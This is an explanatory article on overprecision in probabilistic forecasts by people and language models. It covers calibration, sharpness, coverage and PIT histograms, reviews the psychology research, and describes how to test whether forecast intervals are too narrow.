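# Overprecision in machine forecasts: how to tell when a forecast is too sharp and how wide it should be

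## What it means for a forecast to be too sharp

A forecast of an uncertain quantity gives a best estimate and some indication of how far off that estimate might be. Overprecision means claiming more certainty than the forecaster's evidence and accuracy justify, either by giving a range that is too narrow or by putting too much probability on one outcome. Psychologists have studied this error in people for decades. It now matters for software too, because people ask large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) about future prices, populations and elections, and the models often answer with a range or a probability. A ministry that uses such a range to set its reserves will hold too little if the range is too narrow.

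*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests language models on 1,000 numerical forecasting questions. One is how far demand for silver would exceed supply in 2025, in millions of ounces. Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, both give a central estimate of 135 before the figure comes out. Ines is 90% sure that the answer lies between 120 and 150, and Tom is 90% sure that it lies between 105 and 165. The recorded answer is 117.6, which falls inside Tom's range but outside Ines's. This one miss is only weak evidence that Ines's range was too narrow, since she expected to miss one time in ten.

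Each range comes from a predictive distribution, a forecast that assigns probability to every possible outcome of a quantity. A quantile is the value below which the distribution puts a given share of its probability. Tom's 5% quantile (or 5th percentile) is 105 and his 95% quantile is 165. The range between them is a 90% prediction interval, and 90% is its nominal level, the intended probability that it contains the outcome. A range without a nominal level is hard to check. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked the model GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave an estimate of 4.76 million and, unprompted, a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Such ranges should miss half the time if "plausible" means 50%, but only 5% of the time if it means 95%.

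Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the outcome. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals have coverage close to 90% over many questions. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. We can measure sharpness as soon as a forecast is made (Ines's interval is half as wide as Tom's), but we need to know the outcomes to measure calibration.

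How much does half the width cost? Suppose Tom has it right, and the errors of that shared estimate follow a normal distribution centred on zero with the spread that Tom's interval implies. A 90% normal interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the true standard deviation is 30/1.645, or about 18.2 million ounces. Ines's interval implies half of that, 9.1. It reaches 15 million ounces to each side, which is only 0.822 true standard deviations. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point, her chance of containing the outcome is

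$$2\Phi(0.822) - 1 \approx 0.59.$$

Her "90%" interval covers about 59% of outcomes and misses 41%, four times as many as she allowed for. The same arithmetic at other levels gives:

| Nominal level | Coverage if the stated standard deviation is half the true one | Misses, as a multiple of the stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 48% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 59% | 4.1 |
| 95% | 67% | 6.5 |
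| 99% | 80% | 20 |

The damage is worst for people who care about rare outcomes. Someone who relies on the 99% interval is surprised one time in five instead of one time in a hundred. This calculation assumes that Ines's central estimate is right on average. If her estimate is also biased, coverage drops further, and you can't tell from the coverage figure alone whether the bias or the narrow intervals are responsible.

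### Why calibration is not enough

Forecasts that are too wide look better than ones that are too sharp because their intervals contain the outcome more often. A forecaster who doubles the true standard deviation gets 99.9% coverage from a 90% interval, and Qin and Andriushchenko point out that an infinitely wide interval gets perfect coverage. Both fail a calibration check because their coverage is above 90%, but a forecast can pass that check and still be of little use.

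*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares forecasters in a simulation. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather terms, μ is everything that anyone could know about the atmosphere today. An ideal forecaster sees μ and reports the correct distribution for that round. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and reports the long-run distribution of outcomes (mean 0, variance 2) in every round. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the ideal intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological ones 4.65.

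Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first, so Ines's narrower interval would count in her favour only if, over many questions, her intervals contained the true value as often as she said they would.

Their simulation also shows that a record can look calibrated overall while a good part of it is overprecise. One of its forecasters, borrowed from the meteorologist Hamill, assigns each round at random to one of three students. Two students know μ but centre their forecasts half a unit too high or too low, with the correct standard deviation of 1. The third centres the forecast correctly but uses a standard deviation of 1.3. Together, their 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes. Calculated separately, coverage is about 86% for the two misplaced students and about 97% for the third. To catch this, a tester has to check coverage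 within kinds of question as well as overall.

### Too sharp for what evidence?

Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, qualify the principle by saying that the forecaster maximizes sharpness "on the basis of the available information set". So the right width depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster cannot see μ, the correct width is 4.65 units, because an interval of 3.29 around zero would cover only about three quarters of outcomes. A width of 3.29 is correct for a forecaster who can see μ, since 4.65 would ignore that information.

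The uncertainty left in a forecast has two sources. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 language models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, and to give the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probabilities come from US life tables. A forecaster who knew the tables by heart and always picked the best possible age would still land within the allowed distance only 56.8% of the time, averaged over the questions. The uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster fully knows the process is called aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty. A forecaster who only half remembers the tables also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the process. A forecast interval has to be wide enough to account for both.

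Many authors draw this line differently, by asking whether the uncertainty can be reduced. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model. This rule is convenient, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it can clash with the standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. In Young's construction, a hidden coin toss fixes the answer at place B, while all the data come from place A, where every observation is a fresh coin flip independent of the hidden toss. The forecaster's uncertainty about B is epistemic by any sensible standard, since someone who knew the hidden toss would have none. Yet even a million observations from A would not reduce it, while one observation from B would remove it completely.

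Ten more articles that repeat one analyst's estimate of the silver deficit give a forecaster no new independent estimate. If the forecaster narrows the interval after reading each one, the interval becomes overprecise, however diligent the reading.

A bad record also doesn't prove that a forecaster reasoned badly. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. If an unforeseeable war changes the outcomes of forty questions in the same month, even a careful forecaster will miss many of them. Coverage counts those misses but doesn't measure whether the evidence at the time supported a wider forecast.

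### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model writes a forecast as it writes any text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qin and Andriushchenko's fullest test setting is typical of how people now get forecasts from these models. The model receives the question, a short background note and the resolution criteria, which define what counts as the answer and its units. It can then search a store of about 320,000 news articles, and each search returns one to five articles. The model is instructed to judge whether each article is relevant, give a reason, and decide whether to search again. If it finds nothing relevant, it is supposed to rely on what it learned in training and keep its intervals wide. It then writes a lower bound, a median and an upper bound for the confidence level set in the prompt, usually 90%. Qin and Andriushchenko also tested models with the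 background note but no search, and with the question alone. For a yes-or-no question, a model gives a single probability instead of three numbers.

No step in that procedure computes the bounds from a distribution. The model writes "105" the same way it writes the sentence before it, and its numbers show some habits of human writing, such as a preference for round numbers. In the age-at-death task of Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did so in 61.1%. For three of the models, the researchers also examined the probabilities the network assigned to the answer tokens in the multiple-choice tests. Fewer than 1% of those probabilities were multiples of 5%. They also tended to be higher than the confidence the model stated, so a measurement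 of a model's confidence can depend on which number is used.

A forecast can also become too sharp when the model combines its evidence into one answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *LEAP* that many systems have a single model read everything together and write the final forecast, and they warn that this can collapse the uncertainty between competing outcomes. This setup also makes it hard to trace which article moved the forecast, or by how much.

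### Overprecision and the other kinds of overconfidence

In everyday speech, Ines is overconfident, but that word covers several different mistakes. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts them into three. Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five of ten quiz answers right when she got only three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you did better than others, like a student who thinks she got the best score in the class when half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain about what the truth is, which Moore and Healy describe as a belief distribution narrower than reality warrants. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies they surveyed looked at overestimation, 31% at overprecision and 5% at overplacement, often without distinguishing between them.

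A person can be overprecise while also underestimating their score and their rank. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, imagine someone who leaves an exam sure of having scored below 60% and come last, but who in fact scored 75%, around the class average. That person underestimated the score, underplaced it, and was overprecise about it. A pessimistic forecast can be overprecise as easily as an optimistic one, and so can a forecast from a modest-sounding machine. Researchers have studied the other kinds of overconfidence in language models too. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) describes a test of overplacement in which a model answers in the persona of other people. But for anyone who has to use a forecast, overprecision is the kind that determines how much to adjust its width.

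### Too sharp on a yes-or-no question

For a yes-or-no question, a single probability gives the whole predictive distribution, so there is no interval to measure, but calibration and sharpness still apply. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. A forecast is sharper the closer its probability is to 0% or 100%.

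Probabilities are too sharp when they are closer to 0% or 100% than the frequencies of the events they describe. If events that a forecaster puts at 90% happen 75% of the time, and events at 10% happen 25% of the time, the forecaster is overprecise. Both results are needed to show this. If the 90% events happen 75% of the time but the 10% events almost never happen, the problem is mostly that the probabilities are too high, and pulling them all towards 50% would make the low ones worse. Calibration alone doesn't make probabilities useful either. Where it rains on 30% of days, a climatological forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

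Small gaps between the stated probability and the actual frequency matter a great deal near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives a 99% probability to events that happen 90% of the time, the gap is only nine percentage points, but the events fail to happen ten times as often as the forecasts imply.

Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions also blur Moore and Healy's distinction between overestimation and overprecision. If someone is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and is too sure of the answer, they overestimate their chance of being right and are also too certain about what absinthe is. No response could show one error without the other. The main result of Michael and colleagues, whose models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, is ambiguous in the same way. They suggest asking instead for an estimated score on a whole test and for the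 certainty of that estimate. A model could then be far too sure that it had done badly, which would be overprecision without overestimation.

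## What experiments on people found, and why people are overprecise

Asking for a range around a numerical answer avoids the ambiguity of the absinthe question, because a range can be too narrow whether the person expected to do well or badly. Most of what psychologists know about overprecision in people comes from asking for such ranges and counting how many contain the correct answer.

In a classic experiment described in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982), people estimated ten quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as how many eggs the United States produced in 1965. For each quantity, they named two values, which the truth had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The range between these values is a 50% interval, so about half of the ranges should have contained the right figure. Only about a third did, according to *Overconfidence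 in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991). Alpert and Raiffa also showed some participants how badly people usually do, and pleaded: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a quantile.) The share of ranges that contained the right figure rose from 33% to 43%.

Intervals that should almost never miss do worse. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early research and found that 20 to 50% of true values fell outside people's 98% intervals, when only 2% should have. Moore and Healy put the usual coverage of 90% intervals at less than 50%. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval that is only 40% as wide as it should be covers 49% of outcomes. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for low and high estimates, at a stated level of confidence, on questions such as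 when the first hot-air balloon flew. People's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as calibration required, given how accurate their information was.

People widen their ranges when they know less, but not by enough. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% intervals. Half the students estimated familiar things, like the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and half estimated unfamiliar ones, like the area of Singapore. Without a warning about overconfidence, the upper bound was typically 1.7 times the lower bound for familiar things and 3.6 times for unfamiliar ones. Coverage was 49% for familiar things, close to the intended 50%, but only 29% for unfamiliar ones. A warning in capital letters not to be overconfident raised coverage for unfamiliar things to only 38%.

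### How the question changes the result

Soll and Klayman found that people's overconfidence varied greatly with how they were asked for an interval. In one comparison, people gave 80% intervals in two logically equivalent ways. When they named a whole range at once, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they gave the two ends separately, as a value they were 90% sure was too low and a value they were 90% sure was too high, the range contained the true value 57% of the time.

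Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were overconfident when they produced intervals for a quantity. This overconfidence almost disappeared when they instead stated the probability that a given interval contained the quantity.

A change of format can even reverse the error. Block and Harper recalculated the results of an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. One group gave 10% and 90% quantiles for quantities such as a future level of the Dow Jones index, and these 80% intervals covered about 52% of the true values. A second group saw the first group's typical bounds and judged the odds that the truth lay beyond each of them. They gave each tail a probability of 34% on average, but only 26% of true values fell in each. Their judgments therefore implied a 32% chance that the truth lay between the bounds, where 48% of true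 values fell. This experiment looks like an exception to Moore and Healy's claim that changes of format make overprecision larger or smaller without producing the opposite error.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people's intervals are too narrow because of anchoring, in which a person starts from a best guess and moves too little away from it in each direction to set the bounds. Block and Harper tested this by making some participants write down a best guess first. If anchoring were the cause, this should have left overconfidence unchanged or increased it, but overconfidence fell. Other participants received somebody else's guess. Their ranges shifted towards that number, but they were no more overconfident than people who had received no guess. Anchoring seems to affect where people centre an interval, but it does not explain why the interval is too narrow.

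Winman and colleagues offer a better explanation of the format effect with their naive sampling model, in which people process the cases they know without bias but assume that a small sample looks like the whole population. Suppose someone has to give a range for a city's population, remembers four comparable cities, and reports the range from the smallest to the largest. If the new city is drawn from the same group of cities as those four, it is equally likely to hold any of the five ranks by size. It will be the smallest or the largest two times in five, so the range has a coverage of only 60%, even though it contains every city the person remembered.

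Judging a ready-made interval avoids this problem. If half of all comparable cities have between one and two million people, then on average half of the remembered ones do too, so the share in memory is an unbiased estimate. Winman and colleagues simulated people of this kind and found that they were extremely overconfident when they produced intervals but almost calibrated when they judged them.

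### Professional forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters allows a more realistic test of professionals' forecasts than questions about eggs and balloons do. Each quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks people whose jobs include economic forecasting for the probability that, say, next year's inflation will fall in each of several preset ranges.

Campbell and Moore, in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, analysed 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. As The Irish Times reported in *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Forecasts made in the same quarter are not independent tests, because they are forecasts of the same few numbers, and one unexpected recession can make most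 of them wrong together. That does not excuse the forecasts made with 100% confidence, because a probability of 100% means that nothing, including a recession, could prevent the outcome.

Marco Del Negro found a more mixed result in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. He took the survey's forecasts of output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and divided each squared error by the variance of the forecaster's own predictive distribution. This ratio should average one, but for forecasts made one to two years ahead it averaged between two and four.

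A ratio of four means that the true standard deviation of the errors is about twice the stated one, as it was for Ines, whose 90% intervals covered about 59% of outcomes. If the errors are normal, a ratio of two gives a coverage of

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1 \approx 0.76,$$

so 90% intervals would miss about a quarter of the time.

For forecasts less than four quarters ahead, the average ratio was below one, meaning that these forecasters were slightly more accurate than they believed. Del Negro suggests that differences between forecasters' models and prior beliefs matter more at long horizons, where there is less information about the year in question. His evidence is strongest for output growth more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the uncertainty range around the average ratio included one at every horizon. Individual forecasters also differed widely. For next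 year's growth, some had standard deviations below one percentage point for most of the period, while others were often above two. Dividing a squared error by a small variance gives a much larger ratio, so a few very confident forecasters can raise the average considerably.

*Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (2008) found that experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An expert's estimates are usually closer to the truth, but if the expert's intervals are also narrower by the same factor, they contain the true value no more often than a novice's.

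Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated on yes-or-no events, and some data suggested that they were not overconfident about quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature either. The reviewers could not tell whether this was due to training, experience, special instructions or the quantities themselves. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that participants were only about 3% overconfident, but the participants were giving probabilities for events, a format in which people tend to be less overconfident. The economists in the Philadelphia survey also get regular feedback and are still overprecise, though those who forecast growth two years ahead wait two years for each result, rather than a day as weather forecasters do.

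### Why people fail to allow for their own ignorance

Someone who draws too narrow an interval may underestimate how much the world varies, overrate their knowledge of it, or know they are ignorant but not see that their interval should therefore be wider. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, ran four experiments to separate these explanations.

The researchers asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. Commuting times differ between workers (aleatory uncertainty), and most people don't know exactly how they differ (epistemic uncertainty). Participants set a slider for each range of times to show how likely they thought it was. Since census data give the true distribution, the researchers could compare each answer with both the real spread of commuting times and the spread that the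 participant's knowledge justified.

Their measure of spread is an adjusted version of the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure inequality. It is 0 if a person gives every range the same probability and 1 if all the probability is on one range. To find the calibrated value, the researchers kept the person's ranking of the ranges but replaced the stated probabilities with the true frequencies. This value is low if the range the person thought most likely is rarely the right one. The first experiment had 594 participants and also covered education, home prices, incomes and temperatures. Some participants learned the median of each true distribution before they answered.

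| | Participants' answers | True distribution | Calibrated for what participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median not given | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 |
| Median given | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 |

Participants estimated the spread nearly correctly, so misjudging how much the world varies was at most a small part of the problem. But when they weren't told the median, their answers were about twice as concentrated as their knowledge justified. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Knowing the median made people more accurate by helping them centre their answers, but it hardly changed how concentrated the answers were, even though people without it should have spread their probability more widely.

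In their second experiment, Soll and colleagues tested whether people spread their answers too little because they hadn't thought about what they were missing. The researchers told some of the 672 participants the most common category for the first three questions, then announced that they would no longer do so. This did not lead people to spread their answers more.

The third experiment, with 960 participants, shows where the reasoning goes wrong. One group estimated what share of a city's workers fall in the most common category of commuting times, whichever category that is. Another group picked the category they thought most common and gave the chance that a randomly chosen worker falls in it. The chance has to be lower than the share unless the person is certain of having picked the right category. Suppose you think that 40% of workers are in the most common category and are 60% sure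 which one it is. If you are wrong, suppose that your category holds 15% of workers. The chance that a random worker is in it is then

$$0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.30.$$

Participants did not make this reduction. On average, they estimated the share at 42%, close to the true 41%. They estimated the chance at 41% on average, but the categories they picked contained only 28% of people.

Some participants also rated how sure they were of knowing the most common category. This reminder had no effect on the average answer. Among people who were not at all confident, estimates of the chance were about 14 percentage points lower than estimates of the share, which is the right direction. Among those who were extremely confident, they were about 15 points higher, which makes no sense because no category can hold more workers than the most common one. Soll and colleagues conclude that people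 roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them, so feeling sure of the distribution lowers their estimate of how much the world itself varies.

For a quantity with a mean μ that the forecaster doesn't know exactly, the correct sum is

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance around } \mu + \text{variance of the forecaster's beliefs about } \mu.$$

In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster knows μ. A forecaster who cannot see μ but gives an equally narrow interval has left out the second term, the uncertainty about μ.

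Don Moore, one of the experimenters, has proposed a more general theory, that people are overprecise because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. This would help explain the effect of format. Someone asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone can be wrong in only one way, and that alternative is in the question. An estimate of the silver deficit can be wrong because a mine closes, because solar-panel makers use less silver than expected, or for a reason the forecaster has never considered.

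The third experiment counts against the simplest version of this theory. If people merely forgot that they might be wrong, asking how sure they were should have lowered their estimates, but on average it didn't. The theory fits this result better if people neglect specific alternatives, such as a different category being the most common, rather than the general fact that they make mistakes. Prompts that ask forecasters to consider what they don't know would then have to make them think of specific alternatives. Soll and colleagues imagine their participants objecting that they can't be expected to know what they don't know. The objection is fair, but forecasters can still learn from past errors how much to allow for what they don't know.

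A person's interval can be wider than the true distribution and still be too narrow to allow for being in the wrong place. In an earlier study, *Wide of the Mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance processes with known distributions and found that their subjective distributions were too wide, which seems to contradict the findings above. One process used a Galton board, on which a ball bounces down through rows of pegs into one of several bins. Soll and colleagues point out that people's confidence intervals for the Galton board still contained the outcome too rarely. Participants had spread their probability more widely than the balls really fell, but not widely enough to make up for putting it in the wrong place. Overprecision therefore need not come from a belief that the world is more predictable than it is.

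### How much could be noise

Some of the measured overconfidence could arise even if people had no tendency to be too sure. In *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Glaser, Langer and Weber describe how some researchers argue that random error in people's answers and differences in their knowledge can explain the standard findings.

The argument works well for the hard-easy effect, the tendency of people to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a quiz with two options per question, confidence runs from 50% to 100%. The correct confidence is 50% on questions so hard that everyone is guessing, so any error there must be overconfidence. On questions that everyone gets right, it is 100%, and people can err only by being underconfident. Prims and Moore explain that the same pattern appears whenever people's estimates of their performance are imperfectly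 correlated with their actual performance. A group could therefore look overconfident on a hard test even if its members had no general bias towards certainty.

Random variation in width also lowers the coverage of intervals, because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals have the correct width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. With normal errors, the narrow ones cover about 59% of outcomes and the wide ones about 99%, so overall coverage is 79%. This loss of 11 percentage points is much smaller than the one in the experiments, where coverage often fell below 50%. Soll and Klayman examined this explanation and found that variation in width can produce overconfidence, but that the main cause was intervals that were systematically too narrow.

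The choice of questions can also distort the result. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which lead sensible people to the wrong answer. A small set of questions may include too many of these. Soll and colleagues guarded against this problem by drawing cities at random from census lists, and their participants were still overprecise.

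### Whether people mean what they say

Yaniv and Foster argued in 1995 that people trade accuracy against informativeness, and avoid very wide intervals because they don't help the listener. For example, if a colleague asks when you will finish a report, "between tomorrow and next March" is almost certainly right but useless. On this view, a person who gives a narrow "90%" interval may have a reasonable idea of their uncertainty, but be giving the kind of estimate that is useful in conversation rather than the interval the researcher asked for.

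Two experimental findings support this. In one experiment, people's 99% intervals were about as wide as other people's 75% intervals, which would be very strange if the intervals reflected their real beliefs. In another, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the true value. Their average answer was about six, when it should have been nine, so they knew that their intervals would miss often. Dorst distinguishes being wrong from being irrational, and low coverage alone doesn't show that someone reasoned badly. But the interval is still too narrow for anyone who plans around the stated 90%.

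Most interval studies also give participants no good reason to be honest about width, and simple payments do not fix this. If researchers pay for each interval that contains the answer, participants do best by making every interval enormous. If researchers pay for getting exactly nine out of ten right, participants can give nine enormous intervals and one that is certain to miss.

The experiments by Soll and colleagues answer part of this objection. Participants spread probability over fixed ranges, so they could not narrow an interval to be more informative. They were still overprecise, even though they earned a bonus under a scoring rule that gave honest answers the highest average payment. However, the average bonus in the first experiment was only 55 cents, and the researchers told participants that more accurate answers would earn more without explaining the formula. Larger rewards might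 reduce the error. The wish to be informative probably explains some of the extra overprecision in studies where people give a range directly, but not all overprecision.

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore (2013) penalized misses in one direction more than in the other and measured how far people moved their estimates in response. Suppose that each million ounces by which you underestimate the silver deficit costs you nine dollars, and each million by which you overestimate it costs you one. You should then answer with your 90% quantile, because raising your answer by another million ounces has a 90% chance of costing one dollar and a 10% chance of saving nine, so the expected cost and saving are equal. If their distributions are normal, Tom should move from 135 to about 158, and Ines, who is more certain, only to about 147. The size of the move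 therefore shows how certain people are without asking them for intervals or probabilities.

People in these experiments adjusted their estimates less than their actual knowledge warranted, and their subjective confidence drove the effect. A wish to sound informative can't easily explain this, since they gave a single number whatever they believed. This is still only a partial reply, because a person could feel suitably unsure and not know how far to adjust an estimate, just as participants in the commuting experiments knew they were ignorant but didn't know what to do about it.

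## How to test whether forecasts are too sharp

Few volunteers will answer more than a few dozen interval questions, but a language model can answer a thousand, which is enough to estimate by how much its intervals are too narrow. The test has five steps: fixing a list of questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, recording a full predictive distribution for each, computing coverage at several levels, plotting where the outcomes fell within the forecasts, and computing a proper score.

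### Choosing questions and recording forecasts

Before seeing any forecasts, the tester should write down the questions, their units and the source that will settle each one. The tester should then count every question on the list, because someone who can drop "unclear" questions afterwards will tend to drop the ones the forecasts did badly on.

An outcome is unknown to a language model if it appears in neither the training data nor anything the model can search. Qin and Andriushchenko took their background articles from January to August 2025 and asked about outcomes from September 2025 to January 2026. They tested only models whose documented training data ended before September 2025.

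Waiting for outcomes is slow. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by asking about quantities that already exist but that probably nobody has written down. It filters a large public dataset by up to three randomly chosen conditions and asks for an average, such as how much money a company has typically raised if it is based outside the US, employs more than 10 people and doesn't work in technology. The researchers can compute the answer immediately, and a model is unlikely to have memorized it. But because the answer is already fixed, these questions test only epistemic uncertainty. A model could do well on them and still misjudge how much next year's silver deficit might vary.

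For each question, the tester should record more than one interval. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of the epidemic in the United States, asked teams for a median and 11 central intervals (intervals that leave out equal probability at each end), with nominal levels from 10% to 98%. Seven quantiles are enough for most purposes. The 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% quantiles give a median and central intervals at the 50%, 80% and 90% levels.

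### How many questions it takes

If the questions are independent and the true coverage is c, the standard error of the measured coverage on n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

At a true coverage of 90%, this is 6.5 percentage points on 21 questions and about 1 point on 1,000.

A test with 21 questions can't detect much. A forecaster with calibrated 90% intervals expects about two misses, but will have five or more about 5% of the time. If we call forecasters overprecise only when they have at least five misses, we will fail to catch 37% of those whose intervals really cover 75% of outcomes. With 1,000 questions, the two kinds of forecaster are easy to tell apart, because the calibrated one would have about 100 misses and the overprecise one about 250.

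### From coverage to a widening factor

A coverage of 75% at the 90% level tells us that the intervals are too narrow, but not by how much. To find out, we need to assume a shape for the errors. If they are normal and centred on zero, an interval that covers 75% of outcomes reaches 1.150 true standard deviations to each side, and one that covers 90% reaches 1.645. The forecaster should have multiplied the widths by 1.645/1.150, or about 1.43. In general, for 90% intervals with a measured coverage of c, the widening factor is

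$$k = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.95)}{\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)},$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the normal distribution back into a number of standard deviations.

The factor depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The right-hand column below uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, so large errors are more common.

| Measured coverage of 90% intervals | Widening factor, normal errors | Widening factor, Laplace errors |
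|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.43 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| 60% | 1.95 | 2.51 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.32 |

Sampling error in the measured coverage also makes the factor uncertain. If 75 out of 100 intervals contain the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 66% to 84%, so the normal factor could be between 1.2 and 1.7.

Computing coverage at several levels helps check the shape of the forecast distribution. Ines's coverage figures, 26% at the 50% level and 59% at the 90% level, both give a factor of 2, which fits normal errors. If a forecaster's 50% intervals need widening by a factor of 1.1 but the 95% intervals by 1.8, the middle of the distribution is about right and the tails are too thin, so no single factor will correct both.

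### Where outcomes fall within the forecast

Coverage treats a miss above the interval and a miss below it alike. The probability integral transform (PIT) keeps them apart. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred:

$$\text{PIT} = F(y),$$

where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome. If Tom's and Ines's distributions are normal, the recorded silver deficit of 117.6 million ounces has a PIT of 0.17 for Tom and 0.03 for Ines.

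If a forecaster is calibrated, the PIT values over many questions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate. Intervals that are too narrow give a U shape, because too many outcomes land in the forecast's tails, and intervals that are too wide give a hump. A steady slope up or down suggests that the forecasts are centred too low or too high. A tester who has only quantiles can count how many outcomes fell between each neighbouring pair. If an outcome exactly equals a quantile, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, suggest giving half a count to the bin on each side.

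The table shows, for five forecasters, what share of outcomes would land in each fifth of the forecast distribution if the true errors were normal. Distances are in standard deviations of the true errors.

| Forecaster | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 30% too small | 28% | 15% | 14% | 15% | 28% | 75% |
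| Right width, centre always 0.95 too high | 54% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 4% | 75% |
| Right width, centre 0.95 too high or too low at random | 29% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 29% | 75% |
| Standard deviation twice too large | 5% | 26% | 39% | 26% | 5% | 99.9% |

Three of these forecasters have 75% coverage but don't all need the same correction. A forecaster whose centre is always too high should lower it and leave the width alone. Widening the intervals by a factor of 1.43 would raise coverage to about 92%, but make them 43% wider than necessary.

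Without a histogram, the tester can still count the misses on each side of the interval. If 25 of 100 answers miss, a forecaster who is merely too narrow would have about 12 on each side, while one whose centre is always too high would have nearly all 25 below the interval. Small imbalances mean little, since even a split of 18 to 7 or worse happens by chance about 4% of the time. A tutorial for the `scores` software package also summarizes the histogram by the mean and variance of the PIT values, which are 0.5 and 0.083 for a calibrated forecaster. The mean drops to 0.25 for the forecaster who is always too high. For the one who is too narrow, the mean stays at 0.5 and the variance rises to 0.117.

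Forecasts whose centres are wrong in random directions produce almost the same histogram as forecasts whose intervals are too narrow, so a histogram can't separate the two problems. Someone using the forecasts doesn't need to separate them. A forecaster who can't tell which way the centre is off should widen the interval to include that uncertainty, a step that participants in the commuting experiments left out. But the direction of the error may be predictable. If a model's centres are too high for prices and too low for casualties, separate histograms for each kind of question will slope in opposite directions, and the model needs a separate shift of the centre for each kind rather than wider intervals.

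A flat histogram does not show that the forecasts are good. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster, the climatological forecaster and a forecaster who delegated to three biased students all had nearly flat histograms, so the tester needs a score to tell them apart.

### Scores for width and accuracy together

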